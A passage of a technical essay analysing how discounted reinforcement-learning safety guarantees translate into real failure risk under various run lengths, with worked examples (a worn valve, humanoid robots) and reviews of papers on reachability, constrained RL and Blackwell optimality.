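With these two signal levels, V = 2·E[γ^τ] − 1, so checking that V is at most 0 accepts any discounted risk up to one half, far more than anyone would write into a safety claim. If the signal after a crash is +9 instead of +1, then V = 10γ^n − 1, the accepted risk falls to 0.1, and the sign changes 230 steps before the crash. The scale of the signal for unsafe states therefore implicitly sets the accepted risk under discounting, whereas without discounting, multiplying that signal by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the value.

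V doesn't generally equal the expected worst signal before a random stop. Let γ = 0.5, and let the signal be 0 in the first state, −2 in the second and 1 in every state after that. The run reaches the third state with probability 0.25, so the expected worst signal is 0.25. But the equation gives 1 for the third state, −0.5 for the second and 0 for the first. At the second state, it averages −2 and 1 before comparing the result with the first state's signal of 0, so the chance of reaching 1 doesn't raise the first state's value.

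V can't be higher than the true worst signal, because it averages that signal with others that are no higher. A positive value of the exact solution V therefore still guarantees that the system will fail. A safety claim needs a negative V to guarantee safety, but when V is negative, the system may or may not be safe.

*λ-Reachability* replaces the discounted equation with one that looks ahead a random number of steps, drawn from a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − λ). The learning target is the worst signal along the way. It also includes the estimated value of the last state, with a probability that shrinks as the number of steps grows. If the method always looks one step ahead, its equation reduces to the discounted one. A proof in the appendix shows that the resulting value never exceeds the true worst signal, so it errs in the same direction as the discounted value. The paper suggests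 choosing an average look-ahead that reflects the usual time to failure. That makes sense for a computational device, but if the random stop represented the end of a deployment, its mean would have to come from how long the robot runs, regardless of the time to failure.

They tested the method on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and measured how many of the states that led to a violation each network classed as safe:

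| Test | Discounted equation | λ-Reachability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance on flat ground, simulated | 49% | 0.2% |
| Avoiding obstacles, simulated | 60% | 6% |
| Balance on flat ground, real robot | 45% | 20% |
| Avoiding thrown balls, real robot | 72% | 31% |

The paper attributes the poor results of the discounted equation to slow learning, because each update carries information about a failure back only one step. Discounting pushes the errors in the same direction, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The labels are also uncertain, since the paper assumes that a robot that ends an episode safely would have stayed safe forever.

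*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of discounting for a task in which the system must reach a target without failing on the way. It too describes γ as the probability that an episode continues. Its undiscounted value combines a signal for the target with a signal for failure, and is zero or negative exactly when the system can reach the target safely.

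Here the error is conservative, because an episode that stops before the system reaches the target counts as a failure. Suppose there are no obstacles and the target signal is 1 outside the target and −1 inside. A state n steps from the target then has the discounted value 1 − 2γ^n. At γ = 0.99, this value is positive from 69 steps onward, so the method wrongly classifies the target as unreachable from those states. Hsu and colleagues prove that, for every γ below 1, the system can safely reach the target from any state with a discounted value of zero or less, so the opposite mistake can't happen. As γ rises to 1, the set of such states grows and, under mild conditions, approaches the full set of states from which the system can reach the target safely. They point out that the earlier discounted equation for safety alone has no such guarantee.

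The theorem applies to the exact solution, which a neural network only approximates. In tests with simulated cars, a lunar lander and a pursuit game, the networks' false-success rates ranged from 6.6 to 23.3 percent. A false success is a state from which the network predicts safe arrival but the learned policy fails. The paper therefore treats the learned policy as untrusted. Before the system takes an action, a simulator runs the learned policy forward from the state that the action would lead to, and the system takes the action only if the simulated run succeeds. If the simulator is accurate, no false successes remain. This check does not use γ, so the random stop is again used only for learning.

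### The direction of error

The same asymmetry holds for probabilities. A robot might, at each step, reach its charging dock with probability 0.02, fall over with probability 0.005, and otherwise keep walking. Under geometric stopping, its run can end with an arrival, a fall, or a stop before either.

| Outcome | Without discounting | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the dock first | 0.80 | 0.57 |
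| Falls first | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Stops before either | 0 | 0.29 |

Discounting lowers both the probability of reaching the dock and the probability of falling, so whether it is cautious depends on whether the robot should reach the set or avoid it. It is cautious to claim that the robot reaches the dock with probability at least 0.57, since it does so with probability 0.80 if nobody stops it, but optimistic to claim that it falls with probability at most 0.14.

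The difference comes from the 29 percent of runs that stop early. The first claim treats them as failures to arrive. The second treats them as safe, and so do the guarantees of Wagener and colleagues and Li and colleagues. That is correct if the run really ends there and the stop does no harm. If the robot keeps walking instead, some of those runs will end in a fall. (This compares the discounted figure with a run that has no time limit. Compared with a run of fixed length, it can be too high or too low.)

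*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses the cautious direction. A simple controller provably keeps the system safe inside a base set, a small region near an equilibrium, and a learned backup policy must bring the system there from elsewhere. The authors train this policy on the discounted value of safe arrival, with a separate discount factor β. They prove that this value equals the probability of reaching the base set before any failure and no later than an independent, geometrically distributed stopping time.

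The paper's systems are deterministic, so if the system arrives safely after N steps, the value is β^N. With β = 0.99, a state 300 steps from the base set has a value of 0.05 even though arrival is certain. The paper uses the value to rank policies, not to estimate the chance of success. Policies that arrive rank above those that fail, and earlier arrival ranks above later arrival. The preference for early arrival is useful because the backup policy has a fixed time to reach the base set.

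The safety guarantee comes from a separate mechanism, and its theorem contains no discount factor or random stop. As the system runs, the controller's final layer predicts where the backup policy would take the system from its current state. The layer then changes the proposed action only as much as needed for the backup policy to still be able to reach the base set safely and in time. If the backup policy can do this from the starting state, and the model of the system's motion is accurate, the system stays safe for as long as it runs.

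The experiments used a simulated vehicle that has to stay in its lane and a simulated quadrotor that has to stay below a ceiling. In each task, ten trained controllers ran for 1,000 episodes each without a violation. When the final layer was removed from the trained quadrotor controllers, no episode was safe. A poor choice of β could produce a slow backup policy, which would shrink the region where the system is allowed to operate, but the guarantee would still hold inside that region.

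## How large can the real risk be when runs end differently?

Take a fixed policy whose discounted risk E[γ^τ] is at most δ, and a run whose length is independent of the system but not geometric. Let G(t) be the probability that the run reaches step t. The proof for geometric stopping still works with G(t) in place of γ^t, so the real risk is

P(τ ≤ T) = E[G(τ)],

where G(τ) counts as zero if the system never fails. The conversions below are direct calculations from this formula, not published results, although two published theorems contain one of them. Unless another value appears, γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.1 percent.

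### When the claim holds as stated

If G(t) ≤ γ^t at every step, then E[G(τ)] ≤ E[γ^τ] ≤ δ, and the claim holds without correction. An operator meets this condition by tossing the coin before every step and also ending some runs early for unrelated reasons.

The condition is also necessary if the claim is to hold for every possible system. Suppose G(t) is larger than γ^t at some step t, and δ is no larger than γ^t. A system that fails at step t with probability δ/γ^t, and otherwise never fails, has a discounted risk of δ but a real risk of δ·G(t)/γ^t, which is more than δ.

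A short average run is not enough to meet the condition. The coin gives an average run of 100 steps and a probability of only 0.605 of reaching step 50. A run that always lasts until step 50 reaches it with certainty, so it breaks the condition, and the real risk can be 1.65 times the claim. Even a run that is certain only to take its first step breaks the condition at t = 1, though the factor there is just 1/γ, or about 1.01.

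### Runs of fixed length

Suppose that every run ends at step N. A failure by then has a weight of at least γ^N, so the discounted risk is at least γ^N·P(τ ≤ N), and therefore

P(τ ≤ N) ≤ δ·γ^(−N).

No better bound is possible, because a system that fails at step N with probability δ·γ^(−N), and never fails otherwise, has a discounted risk of exactly δ.

A claim of 0.1 percent therefore allows a real risk of up to 0.27 percent over 100 steps and 15 percent over 500. The bound doubles about every 69 steps. From step 688 it exceeds 100 percent, so the claim no longer limits the risk.

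Even when every run lasts 100 steps, the same as the effective horizon, the real risk can be 2.7 times the claimed risk. This factor is γ^(−1/(1−γ)), which is close to e for any γ close to 1. Ending runs with probability 1−γ at each step gives the same mean length, but most of those runs stop before step 100, while all the fixed-length runs reach it.

Reading the bound backwards shows how strict a discounted claim has to be. To keep the risk over N steps below δ, it is enough to keep the discounted risk below δ·γ^N. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, proved a version of this for learned policies. They start from a constraint on the discounted sum of the probabilities of being safe at each step, and tighten it. The tightened constraint amounts to

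Σ γ^t·P(unsafe at step t) ≤ δ·γ^N,

and they prove that any policy satisfying it stays safe up to step N with probability at least 1 − δ. The sum counts every unsafe step, not just the first, so it is never smaller than E[γ^τ], and the theorem also follows from the bound above. They point out that it does not guarantee safety after step N.

To keep the real risk at or below 1 percent, the discounted limit must be tightened to 0.0066 percent over 500 steps and to 0.00004 percent over 1,000 steps. There may be no policy that meets such a strict limit. Under the theorem, one exists if some policy has a probability of at most δ·γ^N·(1 − γ) of ever becoming unsafe. For 500 steps and a 1 percent risk, that bound is less than one in a million.

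### A coin with a lower stopping rate

Runs might really end at random with a constant rate, but at a lower rate than the guarantee assumes. Let the true continuation probability be γ′, larger than γ, and let

a = ln γ′ / ln γ,

which lies between 0 and 1. Then γ′^t = (γ^t)^a. The function x^a is concave, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The real risk therefore satisfies

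E[γ′^τ] = E[(γ^τ)^a] ≤ (E[γ^τ])^a ≤ δ^a.

| γ′ | Average run | Highest possible risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.1% |
| 0.991 | 111 steps | 0.2% |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 3.2% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 93% |

Runs that are 11 percent longer on average can double the risk. An example of the 50 percent case is a system that is certain to fail at step 688. Its discounted risk is just under 0.1 percent, but with γ′ = 0.999 about half of all runs last long enough to fail.

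A stricter limit on the discounted risk hardly helps here. At γ′ = 0.999, the exponent a is about 0.1, so cutting the discounted risk from 0.1 to 0.01 percent only lowers the bound on the real risk from 50 to 40 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would require a discounted risk of about 10^(−20), which no test could confirm. Recomputing the risk with the right γ is far more effective.

### Runs that never end

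If nobody ever stops the system, G(t) is 1 at every step, and the real risk is the undiscounted risk. That risk can be 1 for any δ above 0, because a system that is certain to fail still satisfies the claim if it fails late enough. Step 688 is late enough for a claim of 0.1 percent, and step 2,062 is late enough for a claim of one in a billion. A robot that acts 50 times a second reaches step 2,062 in 41 seconds.

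This is consistent with the earlier result about γ approaching 1, because how close γ must get to 1 depends on the system. Two recent papers on the probability of success have the same dependence, and neither gives a γ that works for every system. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) study models in which each transition probability is known only to lie in some interval. Their algorithm shrinks its upper estimate by a constant factor at every pass, and they prove that for any given model and relative error, some factor below 1 brings the answer within that error. In *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026), the discount factor needed to establish that a system reaches its target safely depends even on the start state. The paper shows that a single factor works for a compact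 set of start states if the true probability is strictly above the required level at each of them.

Systems that run forever are also often certain to fail. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) distinguishes two cases. If the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves once inside, the chance of staying safe forever is the chance of reaching that region without a failure. Otherwise, it is zero. The paper's example of the second case is a system with Gaussian noise added at every step, where a large enough disturbance will eventually cause a failure however well the controller works.

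Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, used discounting to avoid this problem. Their controller replans at every step under unbounded noise. They limit the discounted sum of the violation probabilities at each step, which they describe as ignoring violations in the far future. With this limit, the controller's planning problem always has a solution if it has one at the start. If a system violates its limits with the same probability v at every step, the sum is v/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1 on the sum allows v = 0.001, or one violation every 1,000 steps on average for as long as the system runs.

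Some systems become safer with time. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, discount the running cost but not the risk, which they write as the sum, over all steps t, of the probability that the first violation happens at t. This sum can stay small only if its terms shrink fast enough. The paper shows that they do when the system's mean squared distance from its resting point decays exponentially, which can happen even with unbounded noise if the noise fades as the system settles.

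With such a decay rate in hand, a discounted claim becomes useful for runs of any length. If P(τ = t) ≤ C·ρ^t for some ρ below 1, then splitting the risk at any step N gives

P(τ < ∞) ≤ δ·γ^(−N) + C·ρ^(N+1)/(1 − ρ).

For example, if C = 0.01, ρ = 0.95 and N = 100, the first term is 0.27 percent and the second is 0.11 percent, so the system has at most a 0.39 percent chance of ever failing. The decay rate alone would only give an upper bound of 19 percent.

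### How typical is the worst case?

In all these worst cases, the system does nothing wrong for hundreds of steps and then fails at one particular step, when discounting gives the failure almost no weight. This holds for any distribution of run lengths. Maximizing E[G(τ)] under a limit on E[γ^τ] is a linear problem with only two constraints (the limit, and probabilities that sum to 1), so the worst systems need at most two possible failure times, one of which can be "never".

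A battery that runs flat or a program that slowly fills its memory behaves roughly like this, and a policy can also learn to postpone a failure. But many systems fail at a steadier rate. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.0001 at every step. Its discounted risk is

0.99 × 0.0001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9999) = 0.98 percent.

The table compares it with the worst case for a claim of 0.98 percent and with a machine whose failure probability rises steadily from one in a million at step 1 to one in a thousand at step 1,000.

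| How runs end | Constant rate | Rising rate | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.98% | 0.96% | 0.98% |
| After 100 steps | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| After 400 steps | 3.9% | 7.7% | 55% |
| After 1,000 steps | 9.5% | 39% | 100% |
| After 10,000 steps | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric, γ′ = 0.999 | 9.1% | 34% | 63% |

All three have practically the same discounted risk. At a constant rate the real risk grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run until it becomes large, so runs that are ten times longer carry about ten times the risk. In that case one can even recover the failure probability per step from the discounted risk:

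p = δ(1 − γ)/(γ(1 − δ)).

A discounted risk of 0.1 percent then means p ≈ 0.00001, which gives a risk of about 1 percent over 1,000 steps. This conversion requires separate evidence that the rate is constant.

For AI agents, that evidence is weak. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one task would then have a 25 percent chance of completing a task twice as long. Failure here means not finishing the task, rather than causing harm. Ord called the evidence only suggestive, and later analyses, including one of his own, concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

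*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind this conclusion can't support it. The data are success rates on tasks of different lengths, which mix easy tasks with hard ones. If every task has its own constant failure rate, the hard tasks drop out early and the average rate seems to fall. A rate that rises within every task can produce the same curve, so however well researchers measure the curve, they cannot use it to rule out late danger.

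Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ. According to Zhao, an anonymous paper used them to correct the estimates and found failure rates that rise during a task. That result still assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption in four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models, using a task whose steps can be checked one by one. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The conversions above also assume that the planned length of a run does not affect when the system would fail. If planning a longer run makes the system fail sooner, failure times measured in short runs are too optimistic for long ones.

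Extra information about the system can exclude the worst cases. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe one standard tool, the stochastic barrier function, which is a nonnegative function B of the state that is at least 1 in the unsafe set. If B is at most η at the start, and its expected value rises by at most β in one step from any safe state, then the risk over N steps is at most η + βN. For the machine with the constant rate, let B be 1 if the machine has failed and 0 otherwise. Then η = 0 and β = 0.0001, and the bound over 1,000 steps is 10 percent, close to the true 9.5 percent. The discounted claim alone allows a risk of 100 percent. With this B, a machine that always fails at step 688 has β = 1, because one safe state leads directly to failure.

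Another way is to require the discounted claim to hold at every safe state the system can reach, not only at the start. If the system is still safe after 100 steps, the claim applies again from there. Each block of 100 steps carries a risk of at most 0.27 percent, so the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 2.7 percent. A claim about the start state alone gives no information over that many steps. The requirement is demanding, though, because a robot that falls over passes through states in which it is still upright but can no longer recover, and its discounted risk there is close to 1. Its designers would have to count those states as unsafe too.

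### A discounted constraint for humanoids and drones

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the same kind of error for a constraint that they use to train real robots. They want the robot to stay safe throughout an episode of fixed length with probability at least 1 − δ. Let the steps run from 0 to N, and let U_t be 1 if the robot is unsafe at step t and 0 otherwise. The constraint used in training is, in its plain form,

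E[Σ γ^t·U_t] ≤ δ/(N + 1) · Σ γ^t.

Without discounting, this does what they want. It limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, and the probability of at least one unsafe step can't be larger than the expected number. Paternain and colleagues had already proved this case. Mestres and colleagues found that discounting improved training in practice, so an appendix calculates what it costs. Every weight in the episode is at least γ^N, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most γ^(−N) times the discounted sum. Inserting the constraint gives

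P(unsafe at some step) ≤ δ·κ, with κ = (1/(N + 1)) · Σ γ^(−t).

The constraint can miss the intended limit by up to δ(κ − 1). For an episode of fixed length, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1.

At the settings in the paper's experiments, however, the gap is very large. Episodes last ten seconds and γ is 0.99. The humanoid acts 50 times a second, so an episode has 500 steps and κ is about 30. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the probability is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The drone acts 100 times a second, so κ is about 2,300, and with δ = 0.05 the bound is 115. If γ were 0.999, the humanoid's κ would be only 1.3, and the intended limit of 10 percent would become 13 percent.

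The proof is not to blame for this, because the constraint itself permits late violations. For the humanoid, the right-hand side of the plain constraint is 0.0199. The weight γ^t falls below that at step 390, so a robot that is certain to become unsafe for one step, 7.8 seconds into the episode or later, satisfies the constraint. (The version used in training also charges the robot for getting close to the edge of the safe set, which makes it stricter, but the guarantee is the same.)

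The repair is to divide the right-hand side by κ, which turns the constraint into

E[Σ γ^t·U_t] ≤ δ·γ^N.

Paternain and colleagues use this same limit, which comes from applying the fixed-length conversion in reverse. It lowers the humanoid's allowance from 0.0199 to 0.0007 and the drone's from 0.005 to about 0.000002. Mestres and colleagues note that the constraint becomes more conservative, but their experiments use the original constraint.

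They judge the results by the share of simulated episodes with at least one violation, which estimates the fixed-length risk itself. In the humanoid walking task, their method had far fewer such episodes than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and reached a similar final reward. The trained policies also worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone. They acknowledge that some of their theory's assumptions don't hold in the experiments and that the robots are much safer in practice than the guarantees imply.

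The measured violation rates are therefore much better evidence about ten-second episodes than the discounted constraint is. They don't cover longer runs, and at γ = 0.99 the repaired constraint can't realistically cover them either, because its right-hand side would be less than 10^(−786) for an hour of walking.

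## What does a policy learn when only discounted risk counts?

In the worst cases, nothing goes wrong for hundreds of steps and then the system fails. Many systems are far from this, but training compares policies and keeps the one with the lowest discounted risk. A policy can lower that risk by failing less often or by failing later.

Take a tank with a worn valve. The controller can replace the valve at the start (option A). This floods the room at step 1 with probability 0.5 percent, and otherwise makes the tank safe forever. Or it can leave the valve alone (option B), and then the valve is certain to burst at step 600. At γ = 0.99 the discounted risks are

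A: 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.495 percent

B: 0.99^600 = 0.24 percent

so a policy that minimizes discounted risk leaves the valve alone. The two risks are equal when 0.005·γ = γ^600, at γ ≈ 0.9912. Above that value A wins. In general, at γ = 0.99, delaying a failure by 69 steps is worth as much as halving its probability, and a delay of about 230 steps is worth as much as cutting the probability to a tenth.

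B is the right choice if runs really do end with probability 1 percent at each step. Of 100,000 such runs, about 240 last long enough for the valve to burst, whereas replacing it would flood the room in about 495. Other ways of ending runs give very different results:

| How runs end | A: replace | B: leave alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.24% |
| After 500 steps | 0.5% | 0% |
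| After 600 steps | 0.5% | 100% |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 0.5% | 55% |
| Never | 0.5% | 100% |

The break-even value of 0.9912 corresponds to an average run of 114 steps, so B becomes the worse choice if runs last only 14 percent longer than the assumed 100 steps. B can beat A by at most half a percentage point, but it can lose by more than 99 percentage points.

Delay does this damage only when the choice is irreversible. If the controller can replace the valve at any time, it waits until the last step at which a replacement still prevents the burst. The risk of a flood is no higher than before, and the valve never bursts. But if the spare part is offered only until a certain step, the controller compares 0.495 percent with γ^k just before the offer expires, where k is the number of steps left before the burst. At γ = 0.99, it accepts the part only if the burst is at most 528 steps away.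 If the offer expires at step 71 or earlier, the controller declines the part, and the valve later bursts.

### When some policy is perfectly safe

The valve example depends on A carrying some risk. A policy that can never fail has a discounted risk of zero, and any policy that can fail has a positive one, so exactly minimizing discounted risk yields a perfectly safe policy whenever one exists, whatever the value of γ.

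Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the discounted sum of violations to be exactly zero where a violation-free policy exists, and they prove that this is equivalent to never violating the constraint. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* has a counterpart for reaching a target, in which discounting doesn't change whether the target can be reached safely.

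Some methods based on safety margins also keep this property. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) offers optional discounting that multiplies the margin t steps ahead by γ^t, which cannot change its sign. The discounted equation from Fisac and colleagues averages margins instead, so the sign can change. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) compares discounted and undiscounted values for a double integrator, a point mass that the controller steers by its acceleration. The values differ in size, but the boundaries where they change sign are well aligned.

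This is less reassuring for a neural network, which only approximates the exact solution. At γ = 0.99, the discounted risk at the start is 0.0024 for the certain burst at step 600 and 0.00004 for a certain failure at step 1,000. Both are indistinguishable from zero for a network with an error of 0.0025.

Ganai and colleagues also consider an agent that can no longer avoid all violations. It then minimizes their discounted sum, in the hope of returning to a region where it can stay safe for good. They prove that if some policy returns there in finitely many steps, then the optimal policy does too for every γ close enough to 1. The result covers deterministic systems and doesn't specify how close γ has to be.

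Suppose a robot can either return by committing one immediate violation of size 5, or stay outside and commit a violation of size 0.01 at every step forever. The discounted total for staying outside is 0.01/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is only 1, so the robot never returns. Returning has the lower total only when γ exceeds 0.998.

### Arriving early at a target

If the discounted event is a success, discounting favors speed instead of delay. Chatterjee and colleagues examine a discounted version of their target problem, in which the agent maximizes the probability of reaching the target before both a failure and a random stop. This objective favors early arrival among the successful runs, but it does not depend on when the unsuccessful runs fail. They warn that a small discount factor may look attractive but still be a poor choice, because the random stop then tends to come early and the agent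 may have little chance of reaching the target first.

The preference for speed can also make the agent less reliable. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) compare a quick policy that succeeds with probability p to one that always succeeds but takes one or two steps longer. If p is 0.9 and the reliable policy needs the second extra step in one run out of ten, the quick policy has the higher discounted value for every γ below about 0.908.

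In a test of this idea on language models that solve mathematics problems, a correct answer after K tokens of reasoning earned a reward of γ^K. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, discounting shortened the answers of Qwen2.5 7B by 22 percent and left its accuracy at 91.1 percent. For a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ reliably shortened the answers but could also make them less accurate.

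Ayoub and colleagues recommend choosing γ by a bisection search for the lowest value that still preserves the undiscounted training accuracy. This is practical because each problem takes only a short run to grade. Tuning γ the same way for safety would require measuring the undiscounted risk, which takes very long runs for late failures or very many runs for rare ones.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

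In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved this in 1962, and such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The discounted values of a fixed policy solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many γ. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a last γ below 1 at which two policies' values cross, and the ranking never changes after it. For the valve, the last crossing is at 0.9912, and A is Blackwell-optimal.

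Beyond the last crossing, postponement only breaks ties. When γ is close to 1, the discounted risk is approximately

P(τ < ∞) − (1 − γ)·Σ t·P(τ = t).

The first term dominates, so a Blackwell-optimal policy has the lowest possible probability of ever failing. Among policies that share this probability, none fails later on average. Ayoub and colleagues prove a counterpart for success in runs of limited length, where a Blackwell-optimal policy succeeds as often as possible and, subject to that, as quickly as possible.

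Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. This threshold can be higher than the value from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, because a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal may tie with it at a higher discount factor. In one of their examples, one action is optimal from γ = 1/2 onwards, but another ties with it at γ = 3/4, so the threshold is 3/4.

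They also show that the optimal choice can switch back and forth between two policies any number of times as γ rises. Their construction uses positive and negative rewards, but switching back and forth can also happen with risk alone. Suppose policy 1 fails at step 1 with probability 8.91 percent and at step 3 with probability 10 percent, while policy 2 fails at step 2 with probability 18.9 percent. Policy 2 has the lower discounted risk for γ below 0.9, policy 1 between 0.9 and 0.99, and policy 2 again above 0.99. So an engineer who raises γ and sees the best policy stay the same for a while can't conclude that it won't change at a higher γ.

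Computing the threshold exactly is difficult, so researchers look for upper bounds that depend only on the size of the problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived one that holds however the states are connected, provided all rewards and probabilities are fractions with a known common denominator. The bound is extremely conservative. For three states, probabilities in thousandths and a penalty of 1 for failure, it guarantees the right policy only from about γ = 1 − 4 × 10^(−122).

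Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, do much better. With n states, probabilities that are multiples of 1/M and whole-number rewards between −W and W, it is enough that

(1 − γ)/γ < 1/(4·W·M^(n−1)·C),

where C is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1. In the three-state case this means an effective horizon of a little over 24 million steps. With ten states it is about 2 × 10^30.

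The bound can't be improved much for three states. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a process in which one action is safe and gives no reward, while the other gives a reward of 1 each time but can start a chain of unlikely events. Each event has probability 1/M, and if one doesn't occur, the process returns to the start. The chain ends in a state that gives a reward of −1 at every step forever. With three states and M = 1,000, the agent keeps choosing the risky action unless its effective horizon is about a million steps.

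Rare failures have the same effect when there are no rewards. Suppose the worn valve bursts with probability one in a million at every step, instead of at step 600. It is still certain to burst eventually, but replacing it has the lower discounted risk only when γ is above about 0.9998. If the probability is one in a billion, the threshold rises to about 0.9999998. So no single γ below 1 works for every system, and a bound on the threshold needs something like M, which rules out arbitrarily small probabilities.

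Passing the threshold isn't always desirable, though. At 50 steps a second, a valve with a one-in-a-billion chance of bursting at each step lasts more than seven months on average, so an operator who needs it for only a day should leave it alone.

### Raising γ during training

Many methods train a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of an action. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use one to train a filter that corrects an agent's unsafe actions, and they describe the filter's discount factor as a random stopping time. The filter earns 1 for every safe step and −1/(1 − γ) for a failure, which includes entering a region where the learned model of the environment is unreliable. If the failure comes after n safe steps, the discounted total is

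(1 − 2γ^n)/(1 − γ),

so maximizing its expected value is the same as minimizing discounted risk.

Their stated aim is to postpone failure for as long as possible, because the unbounded noise in their setting rules out safety guarantees over an infinite horizon. They also use the learned value to derive a lower bound on the expected time to failure. At γ = 0.99, a discounted risk of 1 percent implies an average of at least 458 steps before failure.

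Eisele and colleagues reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established safe reinforcement learning methods, both on CartPole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, and on a simulated walking robot. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor. A pole that can no longer be balanced falls quickly, so even a short effective horizon can include the fall, but slow failures like the worn valve need a longer one.

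A common reply to the postponement problem is to start training with a low γ, where learning is fast, and raise it gradually. This helps because the equation at every stage still has a unique solution, and once γ passes the threshold, the exact solution gives the right policy. For the valve, a final γ of 0.995 would be enough.

The first drawback of a higher γ is slower learning. Bringing the error below 0.001 takes 688 passes at γ = 0.99, about 6,900 at 0.999 and about 69,000 at 0.9999. The amount of data needed can grow even faster. Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods for unknown games whose data requirements grow roughly as 1/(1 − γ)³, so an effective horizon ten times longer needs about a thousand times as much data.

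Errors can also build up, so if each update of the critic is off by at most ε, the final estimate can be off by as much as ε/(1 − γ). For the valve, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 still makes the ranking easier to learn, because the gap between the two discounted risks grows from 0.0025 to 0.54 while the error bound grows only tenfold. But if the choice is between immediate failure probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 percent, the gap hardly changes, and each update has to be ten times more accurate.

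Dewanto and Gallagher report the same trade-off for rewards. On a small navigation task, they found a threshold of about 0.83. Lower discount factors led to worse policies, while values much closer to 1 slowed learning without improving the policy. They add that the threshold is hard to determine even when all the probabilities are known, and that it differs between environments of the same family. They also cite a finding by Petrik and Scherrer that when rewards are rare, a discount factor below the threshold can lead to better learned policies, because the reduction in approximation error outweighs the error from discounting too much. A penalty that comes only at the moment of failure is a rare reward, so a schedule that ends very close to 1 may produce a less safe policy than one that ends at a lower value.

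A higher γ also can't make up for missing data. If every training episode ends after 500 steps, the valve never bursts in training, and the agent has no evidence that the valve should be replaced, whatever the value of γ.

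## How do deployments actually end?

A discounted guarantee describes a run that has the same chance of ending at every step. Real runs end because the work is done, a time limit expires, a person steps in, the system stops to ask a question, a monitor shuts it down or something breaks. With most of these causes, the chance of ending changes as the run goes on. It stays constant only if the cause comes from outside the system, is unrelated to what the system is doing, and is as likely to occur late in a run as early.

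### How each kind of stop changes the rate

A job usually needs some minimum amount of work, so if a run ends when the job is done, its chance of stopping at each step starts near zero and rises later. Suppose a job has ten stages, and at each step the system finishes its current stage with probability 0.1. The job takes 100 steps on average, the same as a run under geometric stopping with γ = 0.99. But about 98 percent of the ten-stage runs are still going at step 50, compared with 61 percent under geometric stopping.

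With a fixed limit, the termination rate is zero before the limit and 1 at the limit. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave its coding agents two hours per session and also capped Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 80 agent turns. For all but one model, the median session took between 3 and 12 minutes, so something other than the time limit ended at least half of those models' sessions. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of coding assistants with simulated users, scales the limit with the number of subtasks. A session ends when every subtask is resolved, when the simulated user loses all confidence in the assistant, or when the user has taken three times as many turns as there are subtasks.

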